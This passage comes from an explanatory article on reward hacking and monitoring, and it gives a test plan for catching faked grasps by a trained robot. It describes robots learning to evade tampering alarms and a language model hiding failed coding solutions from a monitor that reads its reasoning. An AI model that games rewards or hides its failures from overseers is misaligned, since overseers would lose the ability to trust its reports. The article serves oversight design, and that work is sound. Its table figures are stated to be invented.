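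The finding carries over to sensors only in part. A language model can take a shortcut whether or not it writes about it, and it loses little by leaving the shortcut out of its writing. A robot that hasn't picked up a ball can't make a force sensor register the ball's weight by leaving something out. The closest equivalent to Google's penalty is a tampering alarm. If a robot loses reward whenever a covered-lens alarm goes off, it may learn to cover the lens slowly enough to avoid triggering it. A check on the outcome, such as having the robot lift the ball to a randomly chosen height, is harder to evade.

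Concealment may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a model that had learned to hide failed programming solutions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Further training made the monitor more useful again. Rewarding the model only for writing at the same length did not help, and the monitor caught just 3.9 percent of the hacks. A robot that had learned to hide its failures from a camera might likewise become easier to monitor after further training on a better reward, but this is untested.

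### A test plan for a grasping robot

Face recognition laboratories report a separate miss rate for each type of attack, and an overseer can do the same for grasping:

1. List the ways a grasp could look right without being right. A person then steers the arm through 60 examples of each. Someone outside the team adds at least one type and keeps it secret from whoever tunes the detector.
2. Record genuine grasps with different objects and in different light. Set the detector's threshold using these recordings, then leave it alone.
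3. Report the miss rate for each type of fake and the false alarm rate for each lighting condition.
4. Train the policy and save copies of it along the way.
5. Pick apparent successes from each copy at random and check them with an instrument that plays no part in the reward, such as a force sensor read during a lift of random height. A person also checks which object the robot picked up.
6. When an audit reveals a new kind of fake, stage examples of it and add it to the list.

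The third step might produce results like the invented ones below. The last two columns give the success rate the robot needs when acting honestly before faking no longer has an advantage. This rate is 1 − d(1 + L), or zero if that is negative.

| Type of fake | Staged | Missed | Success rate needed, no penalty | Success rate needed, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand hovers in front of the object | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
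| Hand touches the object without gripping it | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0% |
| Hand pins the object against a wall | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0% |
| Hand grips the wrong object | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80% |
| All fakes | 240 | 84 | 35% | 0% |

A penalty of 1 would not deter every kind of fake. The detector catches 65 percent of fakes overall (bottom row), so the average fake earns 1 − 2 × 0.65, or −0.30. But gripping the wrong object earns 0.80 on average, and training would favour it until the robot succeeded honestly in 80 percent of attempts. The overseer should fix that weakness before training begins, for instance with a tag that identifies each object.

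The zero in the top row may also be too low. If the detector misses none of 60 staged fakes, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate and without a penalty, a robot that succeeds in only 2 percent of its real attempts could still earn more reward by hovering.

Because people devise the staged fakes, these test the detector as an impostor would, while the audits in step 5 test it against the policy, which may have found a fake that nobody listed. If 300 randomly chosen apparent successes from one copy of the policy contain no fakes, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that fakes make up less than about 1 percent of that copy's apparent successes. This figure doesn't apply to later copies, because a fake that is rare at one stage can become common with more training.

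The audit should also record side effects in attempts that really succeeded. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, some robots opened both the right drawer and the wrong one. The wrong-drawer failures leave out these attempts, so the researchers separately counted every attempt that pulled the wrong drawer further open. The share of such attempts rose by 15.7 percentage points after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 5.0 after training on true completion.
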